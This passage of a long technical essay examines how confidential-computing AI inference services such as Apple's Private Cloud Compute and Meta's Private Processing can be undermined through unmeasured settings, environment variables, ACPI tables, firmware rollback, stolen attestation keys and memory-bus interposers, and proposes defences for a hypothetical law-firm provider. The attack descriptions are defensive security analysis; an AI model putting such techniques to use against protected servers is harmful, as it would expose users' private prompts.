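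Users' devices require a release to be in the log, but they don't require Apple to have published its image. If Apple listed a release on 1 March and no relevant update came out sooner, it would have until 30 May to publish the image, and the release could handle requests throughout that time. If the release had a log filter that let prompts through, Apple could replace the release in April, and researchers would discover the flaw only after prompts had left the server in the logs.

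Apple couldn't hide the filter by publishing a clean image instead, because the clean image's fingerprint wouldn't match the log. The delay therefore only postpones detection. The prospect of detection should deter a company that cares about its future reputation, but it is less likely to deter an intruder or an employee who plans to leave before it happens.

The delay is probably for security. Private Cloud Compute shares part of its foundations with iOS, so attackers could study an image containing a new security fix to learn how to exploit iPhones that don't yet have it.

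The risk grows as releases become more frequent. If Fernhill adopted a 90-day limit and replaced its software every two weeks, it could retire six releases before it had to publish the first. It could instead publish each image immediately and have the law firms' software reject it for seven days, giving the auditor time to object. Fixes for ordinary bugs would take effect a week later. Urgent fixes would need a shorter wait, which would give a dishonest employee a reason to call a release urgent.

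### Settings that the measurement leaves out

Reading every release isn't enough if settings can change what the software does. Nodes running the same image need runtime configuration because they differ in small ways, such as their names, network addresses and number of GPUs. If the measurement covered these details, each node would have its own fingerprint, and Fernhill would have to list hundreds of them for every release. Designers therefore measure the common image and supply the configuration separately.

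Some separately supplied settings can be dangerous. A setting might raise the log level to `debug`, send logs to another address, or make the node load a different model without changing the measurement.

Attestation may measure only part of a machine's software. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* warns that attestation covers the components a machine loads into memory at start-up, but not application programs and data on its disk. A service has to extend the measurement to those itself, as Meta does with its read-only disk. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation. The lowest covers the processor and its security hardware, and the highest extends to system services, language runtimes and applications. The paper reports that cloud customers often get evidence about the hardware and the machine's initial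 state but little or none about the code that then runs.

Apple's Security Guide has an appendix on services whose configuration Apple can update while they are running, according to the contents list recorded by ConductAtlas.

### Environment variables in Meta's virtual machine

Before its launch, Meta's Private Processing had a serious security gap because its protected virtual machine loaded configuration files containing environment variables after the hardware had measured the software. Trail of Bits recorded the problem as TOB-WAPI-13.

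The danger came from environment variables that change how Linux runs a program. `LD_PRELOAD`, for example, names a library of code that Linux loads into a program before its other libraries. In the auditors' scenario, a malicious insider at Meta uses this variable to load a hostile library that could copy every message to a secret server. The insider would need to control the configuration files and have the library stored where the machine could read it. Users' phones could not detect the attack, because the measured software would still be the approved software and the attestation report would be valid.

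Meta fixed the gap by checking environment variables inside the machine. Besides limiting their names and characters, the system now explicitly checks for dangerous variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`.

The rule on characters makes it hard to hide a command in a value, but it can't block harmful options that the software already supports. For example, `debug` contains only allowed characters. A list of dangerous names can also be incomplete. Python, for instance, has variables that change where it looks for code. Accepting only expected names is safer because it also excludes dangerous names that nobody thought of.

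Trail of Bits concludes from the finding that, as a general rule, a TEE should treat any data it loads as potentially hostile unless the measurement covers it. The tables that describe the machine's hardware to its operating system had also been outside the measurement, and Meta added them to it.

The auditors reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. It deliberately left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity.

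### CVE-2026-20685 and Apple's redirected telemetry

Apple's nodes have much stricter limits on what code can run, but a settings file was enough to send information about requests to the wrong server. Drinor Selmanaj, founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry, discovered the flaw, according to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026). In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Selmanaj traces the flaw to the period before a node is ready for work.

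When a node starts, a program called `darwin-init` runs first, with full control of the system. It fetches the node's configuration and downloads cryptexes, which are signed bundles of code and data. It unpacks and installs them, then restarts the system's software into its normal state. The services that enforce the node's usual rules don't run until this restart, and anything `darwin-init` has written to the node's writable disk remains after it.

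The unpacking code didn't confine a bundle's files to their intended folder, so a doctored bundle could place files elsewhere on that disk. Two checks might have prevented this. Apple's function for validating the bundle configuration was empty in the published source code. The configuration could also specify each bundle's expected fingerprint, but this was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

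Selmanaj used the flaw to plant a settings file for splunkloggingd, the approved Apple program that filters a node's outgoing logs. The program starts when its settings file exists, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, and the planted file made it send telemetry to a server Selmanaj controlled.

The telemetry identified each request, the app behind it, the type of work and the device's group, and included token counts and response times. According to Cyber Security News, Apple's source code marks some of this information as unsuitable for public logging. None of these fields contained the text of a prompt or answer, but an exact token count can link a request to a known document, as with the lawyer's witness statement.

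Attestation never detected the alteration because it covered the approved software and the installed bundles, but not files on the writable disk that could change how that software behaved. A phone would have received the same software measurements from the altered node as from an untouched one.

An attacker would have needed a privileged network position, according to MITRE (2026), the non-profit that maintains the public catalogue of software flaws. That excludes most outsiders but could include a data-centre operator or an intruder who had taken over an operator's account. The attacker would also have had to act while the node was starting. A full restart makes the writable disk unreadable, so the attacker would probably have had to repeat the attack after each one.

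Selmanaj tested the flaw only in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, the virtual node that Apple gives to researchers, so the work doesn't show that anyone redirected real users' telemetry. MITRE's record, published on 18 May 2026, lists no known exploitation and a severity of 6.5 out of 10. That score assumes no effect on the system's integrity, which seems too lenient for a flaw that let an attacker write files with full privileges.

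Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000, the most it offers for an attack on request data from a privileged network position and three times its maximum for an accidental disclosure caused by a configuration mistake. Release 5E290.3 fixed the flaw by improving how the software checks file paths.

The fix closes the route the file took to the disk. But better path checks alone don't include settings files in the measurement, so another bug that wrote to the same disk might have a similar effect. Fernhill could reduce this risk by having its log program read settings only from the read-only image.

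### Judging code, weights, settings and tools together

Husain and Nguyen argue that reviewing a program's code is not enough to establish what a protected server does with data. They say reviewers should also consider model weights, bundles that contain no code, configuration, storage, outgoing connections and tool calls (a model's requests for other software to do something, such as search the web). They call the whole a "complete semantic execution package".

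Its example is Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses Private Cloud Compute to develop photographs from cameras that sign their raw data. The server must read the raw picture to develop it, just as an inference server must read a prompt. Husain and Nguyen express the client's check as a rule. If m(B) is the measurement of a program B, and L is the log of approved measurements, then:

accept B if the attestation of m(B) is valid and m(B) is in L

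The rule doesn't cover what B does with the data. If the log contains one program that keeps no copies of the data and another that secretly does, the client accepts both.

The researchers tested this with two small servers of their own. Both resized and re-encoded 27 public-domain photographs, passed the same simulated attestation and log checks, and returned identical files. One also kept a gradient from each photograph, a set of numbers used to adjust a model during training. That server was at most about 2 milliseconds slower in this test. When the researchers removed its measurement from the log, the client rejected it, so the check was working.

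A gradient sounds less sensitive than a photograph, but this one contained a small copy of the picture. In the first layer of their model, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results together, and then adds a number called a bias. For an input x:

gradient for the weight = gradient for the bias × x

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input x, as long as the bias gradient isn't zero. If the weight gradient is 0.014 and the bias gradient is 0.02, the input was 0.7. The server needed about 48 kilobytes per photograph to recover a 64-by-64-pixel version almost exactly. The method is this accurate because each gradient came from a single picture and a simple first layer, but it shows that a promise to delete users' data should also cover anything the server calculates from it.

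The experiment provides limited support for the argument about the whole package. Husain and Nguyen approved both programs themselves, so the client was certain to accept both. The two programs also had different measurements, and a reviewer who read the second program would have found the code that saved the gradient. The researchers used neither Apple's servers nor its Virtual Research Environment, and they don't claim that Apple trains on these photographs. Because the hidden behaviour was in the code, the test provides little evidence about weights, settings or tool calls.

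CVE-2026-20685 shows that a settings file can redirect data without any change to the code. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes an attack that swaps a model's weights as a server loads them. A server that measures its code but not its weights could therefore run an unapproved model without changing its fingerprint.

Suppose Fernhill lets its chatbot call a tool that searches a database of court decisions. The code sends whatever the model writes to the address in a settings file, which belongs to a respectable search company. The model has learned to write detailed queries because they find better cases. A reviewer could reasonably approve the code, the settings file and the model separately, but together they send the facts of a client's divorce to a company outside the protected machine.

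This example supports reviewing the parts together, but weights are hard to review. A 140-gigabyte model contains 70 billion numbers, and no auditor can rule out every harmful behaviour by reading them. Fernhill can measure the weights so that nobody can replace them unnoticed, and then limit what any model on the node could do with a question. If the node can't store data or open outgoing connections, a harmful model has few ways to leak the question. Husain and Nguyen recommend similar limits for Apple's photograph service, allowing exceptions only when the work requires them and an independent reviewer has checked them.

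*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes certifying a program's properties instead of asking customers to recognize its fingerprint. In one example, a vendor gives customers a certificate about a private script, and the operating system's records prove that the certified script is the one running. If the audit can establish a claim such as "this program keeps no data," customers could check it without seeing the code. But the certificate doesn't cover settings or weights that the audit didn't examine. The script may also run on a machine that isn't a TEE, where an administrator might still read the data.

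### Sorting Fernhill's settings

Fernhill should first list everything its software reads that isn't in the measured image. This includes environment variables, files on the writable disk, values from the host and anything the node downloads. The list should also include files that don't normally exist, because creating one can change what the software does. Apple's log program, for example, started only when someone created its settings file. Fernhill can find many of these inputs by recording every file and variable that each program tries to read on a test node.

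It can then ask three questions about each setting, in this order.

1. Does the production service need it? If not, the setting is **forbidden**. Fernhill removes the code that reads it where possible, and the node refuses to start if someone supplies it.
2. Could any value change which code runs, what the node records, where data goes or who can read it? If so, the setting is **measured**. Its value goes into the image, and changing it requires a new release.
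3. Does the setting have to vary between nodes or change often? If so, it is **restricted to safe values**. Code in the measured image checks each value against a fixed list or range and rejects everything else. If it doesn't have to vary, Fernhill can put it in the image too.

| Setting | Worst that a bad value could do | Group | Fernhill's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `LD_PRELOAD` | Run an attacker's code | Forbidden | The node won't start if it is present |
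| Variable that turns on GPU dumps | Write prompts and weights to a file | Forbidden | The node won't start if it is present |
| Log filter rules | Let prompts leave the node | Measured | Stored in the image |
| Fingerprint of the model's weights | Load an unapproved model | Measured | Stored in the image |
| Maximum simultaneous requests | Slow the service or make requests fail | Restricted | A whole number from 1 to 64 |

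Some dangerous settings have to vary. For example, Fernhill may run a log gateway in each data centre, so the gateway address can't be the same everywhere, but a wrong address would send the logs to a stranger. Fernhill can put the gateways' public key in the image and have nodes encrypt every record with it. A stranger who received the records could then see their size and timing but couldn't read them. With that protection, the address can go in the restricted group.

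The client has to check hardware-controlled settings, such as debug mode, because the software inside the machine can't be relied on to report them. Continuum, a product from the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems, does this by enforcing a manifest during attestation. The manifest states whether a machine may run in debug mode and sets limits such as the lowest acceptable bootloader version.

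Restricted settings can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose one setting controls how often a node reports its token total, and another sets the minimum number of requests per report. Reporting every 10 seconds is reasonable on a busy node, and reporting after a single request may be acceptable if the figures leave only once a day. Together, these values would make the node report the exact length of a lawyer's prompt if it were the only one sent at three in the morning. Fernhill should set one rule for both, such as a minimum of 100 requests whatever the interval.

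The node should read all its settings once, before it obtains any keys, and accept no changes until it restarts. Fernhill then has to test the rules with bad values. Trail of Bits concluded that such testing could have caught many of the problems in Meta's system. In these tests, changing a measured setting should change the fingerprint, an out-of-range value should produce an error, and a forbidden variable should stop the node from starting. Fernhill needs to repeat the tests for every release, since an updated library may read a variable that the previous version ignored.

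## Closing access through firmware, host machines and repairs

Fernhill's rules for releases and settings apply inside a virtual machine, but the cloud company owns the server it runs on. That server has its own operating system, firmware (the software built into chips and circuit boards) and a second small computer for remote management, and technicians can open its case. Anyone who can read the virtual machine's memory by one of these routes doesn't need the shell that Fernhill removed.

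### What lies beneath the node

The small computer is the baseboard management controller (BMC), listed in Fernhill's inventory as the management controller. It keeps running while the rest of the server is off. The table shows what an operator could do at each layer and how much a TEE helps.

| Layer | What an operator could do with it | What a TEE blocks | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Read the virtual machine's memory, attach devices, stop the machine | Reading or changing the memory | Hostile input, side channels, shutdown |
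| Processor firmware | Switch off the isolation, sign false attestation reports | Firmware without the maker's signature | Old or flawed versions that the maker signed |
| GPU firmware | Expose prompts and weights in GPU memory | Firmware that fails the GPU's authenticity check | Old or flawed versions that the node still accepts |
| Management controller | Restart the server, start it from another disk, rewrite firmware | Reading the memory, passing off another image as the approved one | Shutdown, a return to old firmware |
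| Technicians | Remove parts, attach devices to the circuit board | Reading plain text from the memory chips | Attacks on the processor or its connection to memory |

Processor firmware is the most sensitive layer because it enforces the TEE. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor runs the firmware that signs attestation reports. Someone who takes over that firmware can sign a report that shows the approved measurement even though the node is running different software.

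The hypervisor can't read the node's memory, but it still controls when the node runs. ANSSI cites attacks in which a hostile host infers secrets by running a protected program one instruction at a time or by monitoring the processor's performance counters. Processor makers don't claim to prevent some of these side-channel attacks.

At start-up, Meta's virtual machine compares the GPU's firmware with expected values built into the machine's own image, according to *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the Trail of Bits audit. If NVIDIA withdrew a flawed firmware version, Meta would have to release a new image before its nodes rejected that version. Meta planned to add a check for withdrawn versions that works without a new release.

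### Hardware tables that contain code

When Linux starts, it reads ACPI tables, which describe the machine's devices and how to operate them. A table can include a small program that Linux runs while it sets up a device. On a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables, and Meta left them out of its measurement. Hess and colleagues recorded this as TOB-WAPI-17 and rated it high severity.

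The auditors tested the gap by describing a nonexistent device to the protected machine. The device's set-up program wrote a marker to a memory address the auditors had chosen, and they later found it there. Memory encryption didn't prevent this, because the machine's own operating system wrote the marker. According to Trail of Bits, a hostile administrator could use the same route to extract messages or keys, and the attestation report would remain valid.

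Meta fixed the problem with a new bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader contains the expected fingerprint of the tables and checks the tables supplied by the host against it. Because the processor measures the bootloader, the phone's check now covers the expected fingerprint too. Hess and colleagues also advised Meta to publish the tables themselves so that outsiders could read them.

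The host controls many other inputs, including interrupts and the data that device drivers receive, and ANSSI advises treating all of them as hostile. The auditors of Meta's service recommended an automated code checker that finds drivers accepting data from the host. The checker flagged a driver for a hardware switch that Meta's machine did not appear to need. A host could have activated this driver by presenting a fake switch. Fernhill can run the same checker to find more drivers to leave out of its kernel.

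Some protections also depend on the host's software. AMD lets a virtual machine refuse to start on a server that has risky features, such as memory-expansion devices that could help an attacker tamper with memory. In 2025, Meta couldn't enforce several of these rules because its kernel didn't support them yet. Hess and colleagues listed the finding as partly resolved.

### How firmware updates can reopen access

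After a firmware update fixes a flaw, the older version is still available, and the maker's signature on it is usually still valid. An operator who reinstalls that version brings the flaw back. The client therefore has to check the firmware's version as well as the measurement of the node's software.

Meta's client checked the firmware's patch level, but it relied on the level in the attestation report, which the firmware fills in, when it should have used the level in AMD's certificate for the signing key. The processor derives a different signing key for each patch level, and AMD issues a certificate for each key that states its level. Firmware at level 10 can derive the keys for levels 10 and below, but not for level 11.

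Suppose an attacker takes over a processor whose firmware is at level 10, when the client requires level 15. The attacker's firmware writes "15" in the report and signs it with the level-10 key. The old client would have accepted the report, but the fixed client compares it with AMD's certificate, which says "10", and refuses to connect. The missing check was TOB-WAPI-8, another high-severity finding. In the auditors' scenario, a Meta engineer buys a chip with old firmware, exploits a vulnerability published in 2021, and uses the false report to intercept users' messages.

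On some processors, requiring a minimum firmware version is not enough. Researchers had already shown a cheap attack on AMD's Milan chips that disturbs the chip's voltage during startup and extracts the signing keys for every patch level, including future ones. An attacker with these keys can forge a report that passes the corrected check. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to use only AMD's next generation, Genoa, or later, for which nobody had published such an attack at the time.

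Firmware updates also depend on AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, which decide what to sign and which neither Fernhill nor its cloud provider controls. A signature offers no protection if the manufacturer signs a harmful update by mistake or under government pressure, and ANSSI points out that confidential computing assumes an honest manufacturer. The signature check can also fail. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a flaw in AMD processors, announced in February 2025, that let anyone with full control of a host compromise the confidential virtual machines on it. The flaw was in how the processors verified microcode, the lowest layer of their firmware, and ANSSI cites it as an example of weak cryptography.

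The virtual machine has its own firmware, which runs before its operating system. Cloud companies often supply it, and ANSSI complains that customers often can't review or replace it. Meta supplied its own, but its engineers compiled it by hand and kept it in an internal storage folder. Hess and colleagues describe how one engineer could have swapped in a version that compared only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte fingerprint before starting Linux. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer that tried 10 million altered files a second would find a match in about seven minutes on average, and the matching file could contain a login for the engineer. Meta now builds such files from recorded source code or checks them against recorded fingerprints.

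### Patching a fleet after each new flaw

Flaws in this layer appear regularly. In the first eight months of 2026, Google Cloud published four bulletins about firmware beneath its confidential virtual machines.

| Date | Technology | What the flaws could allow | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Intel TDX | Disclosing information, gaining privileges or disrupting service | High |
| 14 April | AMD SEV-SNP | Making the unit that controls devices' memory access write into the virtual machine | Medium |
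| 14 April | AMD SEV-SNP | Changing firmware settings and memory routing to expose or alter data | Medium |
| 11 August | Intel TDX | Bypassing attestation checks, reading restricted registers or decrypting memory | High |

Exploiting the AMD flaws requires a malicious hypervisor, and exploiting the August flaws requires a privileged attacker on the host. The February flaws generally require privileged access too. A TEE is supposed to shut out these people and programs. Google had fixed its servers by the time it published each bulletin, and it told most customers that they didn't need to do anything.

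A service that promises to exclude its host can't rely on the host's word, because attestation was meant to replace it. For the microcode flaw of 2025, Google listed the minimum versions that a customer could look for in an attestation report: 4 for the bootloader, 24 for the SEV-SNP firmware and 219 for the microcode. Fernhill can put such minimums into the lawyers' software, but it needs a separate set for each processor model.

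Fernhill can raise the minimum firmware version only after the whole fleet has been updated. If it did so first, the lawyers' software would reject every node. Fernhill has 200 nodes and might allow 20 of them out of service at once. The cloud company updates the firmware under those 20, restarts them, and returns them to service once they attest to the new version. If each batch takes 45 minutes, the whole fleet takes seven and a half hours. Until Fernhill raises the minimum, an insider who keeps one server on the old firmware can still receive questions there.

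Cloud operators avoid this disruption on ordinary servers by moving running virtual machines to other hosts (live migration), but Meta forbids this for its protected machines. Google Cloud has offered live migration since April 2026 for some confidential virtual machines that use AMD SEV, which is older than SEV-SNP. Fernhill does not need live migration, because a drained inference node has no conversations left to move.

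Clients also need the new minimum firmware version. WhatsApp's minimum versions are in the app's source code, so a phone that hasn't updated WhatsApp will keep accepting older firmware. Fernhill could publish the minimum in a signed file that its auditor also signs, and have the lawyers' software block all sending if its copy is more than two days old. A failure at Fernhill could then lock every lawyer out after two days. The key service that releases the weights needs the same minimum, because a thief with an old machine would request the weights too.

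Old software images need a similar limit. heise reported that both audits of Meta's service criticized it for not checking whether a node's software was current. In response, Meta made the log's proofs for its virtual-machine images expire after three weeks, so its staff have to renew the proof for any image they want to keep using.

An update can also break the attestation check. In October 2025, a firmware update on Google's AMD machines changed the format of attestation reports, and Google Cloud warned that software written for the old format might fail. A client that can't read a report should refuse to connect, but if clients couldn't read the reports from any of the 200 nodes, Fernhill's engineers would be tempted to switch the check off. Updating one node first would reveal the problem while the other 199 still worked.

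### A stolen key or someone else's processor

An old attestation report can mislead a client even if it came from up-to-date firmware. Each of Meta's protected machines had a private key for users' connections, and its attestation report contained a fingerprint of the matching public key. The machine presented the same report to every phone. An attacker who extracted the private key once could copy the key and the report to an ordinary server and impersonate the protected machine from then on. Hess and colleagues recorded this as TOB-WAPI-7, also a high-severity finding.

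In this scenario, the engineers who want to read messages have no access to Meta's protected servers. They buy an AMD processor, run Meta's genuine software on it, and attack its memory to steal the key. They do this in their own workshop, where nobody is watching and they can take as long as they like, and they need to succeed only once. They then bring the key back and place a server inside Meta's network that intercepts users' requests.

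Meta fixed this by having the phone contribute a random number to each connection. The report must include that number, so an attacker can't answer with an old report and a stolen connection key. The machine must therefore obtain a new report for each connection, and the phone can't save time by reusing an earlier one, as the *OpenPcc* client can.

The random number doesn't help if the thief has the processor's signing key, because that key can sign a new report for any number. Such keys from compromised AMD processors were freely available online, and AMD still issued seven-year certificates for those chips. The WhatsApp client accepted any genuine AMD processor, regardless of its location or owner. This finding, TOB-WAPI-10, was also high severity.

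Meta has only partly fixed this problem. It now records each processor's identity when it enrols a server, watches for unexpected changes, and publishes a fingerprint of each processor's certificate in a log run by Cloudflare. But a processor tampered with before enrolment would be logged like any other, and outsiders can't tell from an entry whether the chip is sound. Meta told the auditors that a future design would resolve the issue with cryptographic proof of each host's identity.

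Fernhill doesn't own its servers, so it would need a signed list of processor identities from the cloud company. It should also ask which kind of signing key the processors use. AMD can give a provider a single key to share among its chips instead of a separate key for each. Hess and colleagues advise against the shared key, because an attacker who extracts it from one chip could forge reports without that chip appearing in a log.

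### Attacks on the connection to memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory. Data on that connection is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same content at the same address always encrypts to the same value. Intel (2025) explains that an attacker who records enough traffic can build a dictionary that translates encrypted values into plain ones, if the data has few possible values.

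The attacks Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, work on servers with DDR4 memory. The devices they use cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). KU Leuven says the hardware for Battering RAM costs less than €50 and the attacker needs only limited access to the server's motherboard. Battering RAM also gets past the updates Intel and AMD released in response to BadRAM, an earlier memory attack published by KU Leuven researchers.

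TEE.fail, by the WireTap researchers, extended the method in October to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Schneier notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel and that the attack takes about three minutes. An outsider would struggle to get physical access to the server or compromise its kernel, but a hosting company employs people who can do both. Fernhill should therefore ask the cloud company to ensure that nobody who can enter the server room can also log in to a host.

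Separating the jobs protects only the servers in that room. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail can extract attestation keys, and that an attacker can use them to undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode and run AI workloads with no protection. The attacker could extract the keys from their own server, so locking the data centre doesn't prevent this attack unless the client also checks that the processor is on the provider's list.

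AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because SEV-SNP isn't meant to resist physical attacks, and Intel takes the same position on interposers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers recommended software countermeasures, which would probably be expensive, and that there was no evidence of the attack in real use. AMD's option to hide encrypted memory from the host didn't stop the attack.

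This means Fernhill has to trust the cloud company with physical access to the servers. ANSSI advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their provider to change providers or use their own hardware in a place they secure themselves.

### Apple's measures on Google Cloud

Apple faced this problem when it moved part of Private Cloud Compute into Google's data centres, and it chose not to rely on the TEE alone. It treats the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the system it has to secure, and holds them to the same rules on outside inspection and privileged access as the node itself.

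This gives reviewers much more software to examine, but it deals with attacks that encryption doesn't stop. A side-channel attack from the host requires someone to run hostile code there. If the host has no shell and accepts only approved software, an administrator has no easy way to do that. These restrictions should also make TEE.fail harder, since the attacker needs control of a kernel.

Besides the open-source host software, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla point to Google's Titan chip, which helps ensure the integrity of the server and its start-up process. According to an older Google Cloud post, the company uses such checks across its fleet, and a server whose start-up software fails verification doesn't get access to resources on Google's network.

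Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, which it presents as a defence against supply-chain attacks, such as a server tampered with before it leaves the factory. The ledger could also exclude processors from outside the fleet, which Meta's client originally accepted, if each processor is checked against it before receiving a request. Apple's announcement doesn't describe such a check.

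Apple requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A root of trust is the hardware whose signature the rest of the attestation depends on. If the two are Intel's processor and Google's Titan chip, a thief who extracted Intel's key with an interposer could forge Intel's signature but not Titan's. Requiring two roots also limits the damage if one vendor signs bad firmware. The second root doesn't encrypt the memory again, so someone with an interposer on a listed server might still learn something from the memory traffic. For protection against that, the service depends on the locked host and on security guards. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* includes physical data-centre security among its layers of defence.

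Not all of these protections were working at launch, and in June 2026 Apple didn't say which ones it would phase in during the summer preview. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that later that month Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, described an environment with attestation for both the host and its virtual machines. He placed defences against side channels and hardware tampering in the highest of four security levels.

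As of early December, Apple did not appear to have announced that the phase-in was complete. It had promised to cover Google Cloud in an update to its Security Guide later in the year. The revised contents list recorded by ConductAtlas has a chapter on hardware integrity, but no chapter title mentions Google Cloud. Until Apple publishes more, it is safest to treat the host protections as promised but unconfirmed.

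Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on the controls over the system that provisions Apple's nodes. The report covers May 2025 to April 2026, a period that ended before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres. Apple says such reports cover how it provisions, verifies and protects nodes, and that the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services.

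### Rules for repair and disposal

A technician with a legitimate reason to open a server has the access that an interposer attack requires. Fernhill can't supervise repairs in a rented data centre, but it can write rules into its contract and ask for evidence that the cloud company follows them. Several of the rules below adapt the advice that Hess and colleagues gave Meta.

1. **Empty the server first.** Staff drain the node and cut the power before anyone opens the case. The keys that encrypted its memory are then gone.
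2. **Withdraw its identity.** The server loses its place on the approved list before the repair starts. A switch on the case can enforce this if the server keeps the private key for its certificate only in memory, because opening the case cuts the power and erases the key.
3. **Send two people.** One does the repair and the other checks that nothing extra goes in. Neither can log in to the host.
4. **Inspect and seal.** Security staff close the case with a numbered seal and keep the number to themselves, so that a technician can't replace the seal unnoticed.
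5. **Reinstall the firmware.** The cloud company loads fresh copies on the processor, the GPUs and the management controller, and the server has to pass attestation before it rejoins the list. A new processor needs a new entry.
6. **Destroy storage.** Disks and other parts that keep data without power never go back to the manufacturer under warranty, even if their contents are encrypted.

If each of Fernhill's 200 servers needs opening once every two years, the cloud company will do about two such inspections a week. Each inspection takes a server out of service for longer than an ordinary repair would, so Fernhill has to rent a few spares.

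The management controller lets someone do some of a technician's work remotely, so its use should be restricted between repairs. The cloud company should put it on a separate network, disable the functions that start a server from a remote disk or show its screen, and require a second person's approval to rewrite firmware.

A retired processor contains no prompts, but it is still dangerous because its signing key works. A buyer could spend months extracting the key and, if the processor's identity were still on the approved list, use it to pose as one of Fernhill's nodes. Fernhill should have the identity permanently removed from the list on the day the server leaves the building, and should ask the cloud company to destroy the processor instead of selling it.

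## Handling outages without logging in, and what that costs

The repair rules apply once somebody knows which server is faulty. On an ordinary service, an engineer would find out by logging in. Fernhill's engineers can't log in, so they have to find the fault and end the outage using only approved metrics, short crash reports and a handful of fixed commands.

Engineers often don't need to log in to end an outage, because they can end many outages before anyone understands the cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined severe incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and 2024. Engineers ended only 7.6% of them by changing code. In 47%, the service recovered by itself, or engineers returned to an earlier version or added, restarted or bypassed machines. None of those actions requires reading a prompt, although the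 engineers may have read logs before choosing one.

### From the first alarm to the fix

Suppose Fernhill installs a new release and requests with long documents start to fail. The number of error codes from nodes across the fleet rises. Once a minute, a monitoring program also sends synthetic requests, which are invented prompts with known answers. The program should use the same client software as the law firms, including the attestation check. Otherwise the nodes could appear healthy while every lawyer's computer refused to connect to them. Some of the invented prompts should be as long as a witness statement, since short ones would succeed throughout this outage.

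Automatic alerts still miss many incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports that, of 156 severe incidents in Microsoft's inference service from April to June 2025, alerts caught about 74% before customers complained. In the older and broader Microsoft data, Chen and colleagues found that people reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for the company's other cloud services. Fernhill therefore needs a support desk that counts complaints and compares them with recent releases.

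If the errors come from a single node, the engineer drains and reboots it. Confidential GPUs sometimes need a reboot. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that earlier test programs could leave a GPU working slowly while showing 100% utilization. In one early run, this made a 2% slowdown look like 16%.

Rebooting also takes longer on a protected machine because the processor encrypts everything it sends to the GPU. In the benchmark, that connection carried 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, a 140-gigabyte model would take 40 seconds to load instead of about three. The researchers did not measure how long attestation and the virtual machine's own start-up take. If the fault returns after the reboot, the engineer replaces the node and sends the server for repair.

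On this Tuesday every node is failing, so she goes straight to a rollback, which reinstalls the previous release. The rollback works only if the clients and the key service still accept that release. Fernhill should keep one earlier release approved until the new one has run for about a week, unless the old one has a security flaw. It should also withdraw the bad release. Meta publishes its list of withdrawn software every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours. A hostile host that held back the newest list could keep offering a withdrawn image for up to a day.

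The lawyers can work again, and the engineers can take their time. Guided by the crash reports, they run the bad release on a test node with long invented documents until it fails in the same way. Then they write a fix and release it through the normal process, starting with a few nodes.

### Faults that a reboot doesn't explain

| Fault | What ends the disruption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bad release | Rollback | A bug to find on a test node |
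| Failed hardware | Draining and replacing the node | A part to change |
| Crash caused by a particular prompt | Reboot | The same prompt can crash the next node |
| Rare numerical error | Rollback, if anyone notices | Wrong answers that look like ordinary ones |
| Slow memory leak | Scheduled reboots | The leak |
| Suspected intruder | Reboot | No record of what the intruder read |

The procedure deals well with bad releases and broken hardware. The other four faults are harder because the evidence is either in a user's prompt or in memory that the reboot erases.

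A prompt could crash any node that processes it. If the lawyer's software retries three times, submitting that prompt once can bring down four nodes. If she resubmits it every two minutes and each node needs 10 minutes to recover, she could unknowingly have 20 nodes out of service, a tenth of the fleet. Fernhill can limit retries after a crash. It can also slow down a single law firm's traffic, because its front-end server can identify which firm sent a request.

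Chen and colleagues describe an incident that Microsoft's engineers ended partly by identifying and blocking a malicious user who had bypassed a limit on batch size. This remedy is harder for Apple and Meta because they hide users' identities from their own servers.

To find the bug, somebody has to learn what was unusual about the prompt, and the lawyer may not be allowed to share the text. Fernhill could set aside one locked node where the lawyer's software would resend the failing text in smaller and smaller pieces until it found the shortest one that still caused a crash. She might be willing to send the engineers a single odd character, or a table with its words replaced.

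Rare numerical errors are hard to notice because a node that gives a wrong answer still reports success, so the error count doesn't rise. Chen and colleagues classified 14.5% of the severe incidents as cases where the service returned a reply without an error but the reply, or the content filter, was wrong. Some faulty GPUs produced gibberish. A node could count replies that switch alphabets mid-sentence and export only the count, but that would miss a fluent answer that cites the wrong statute.

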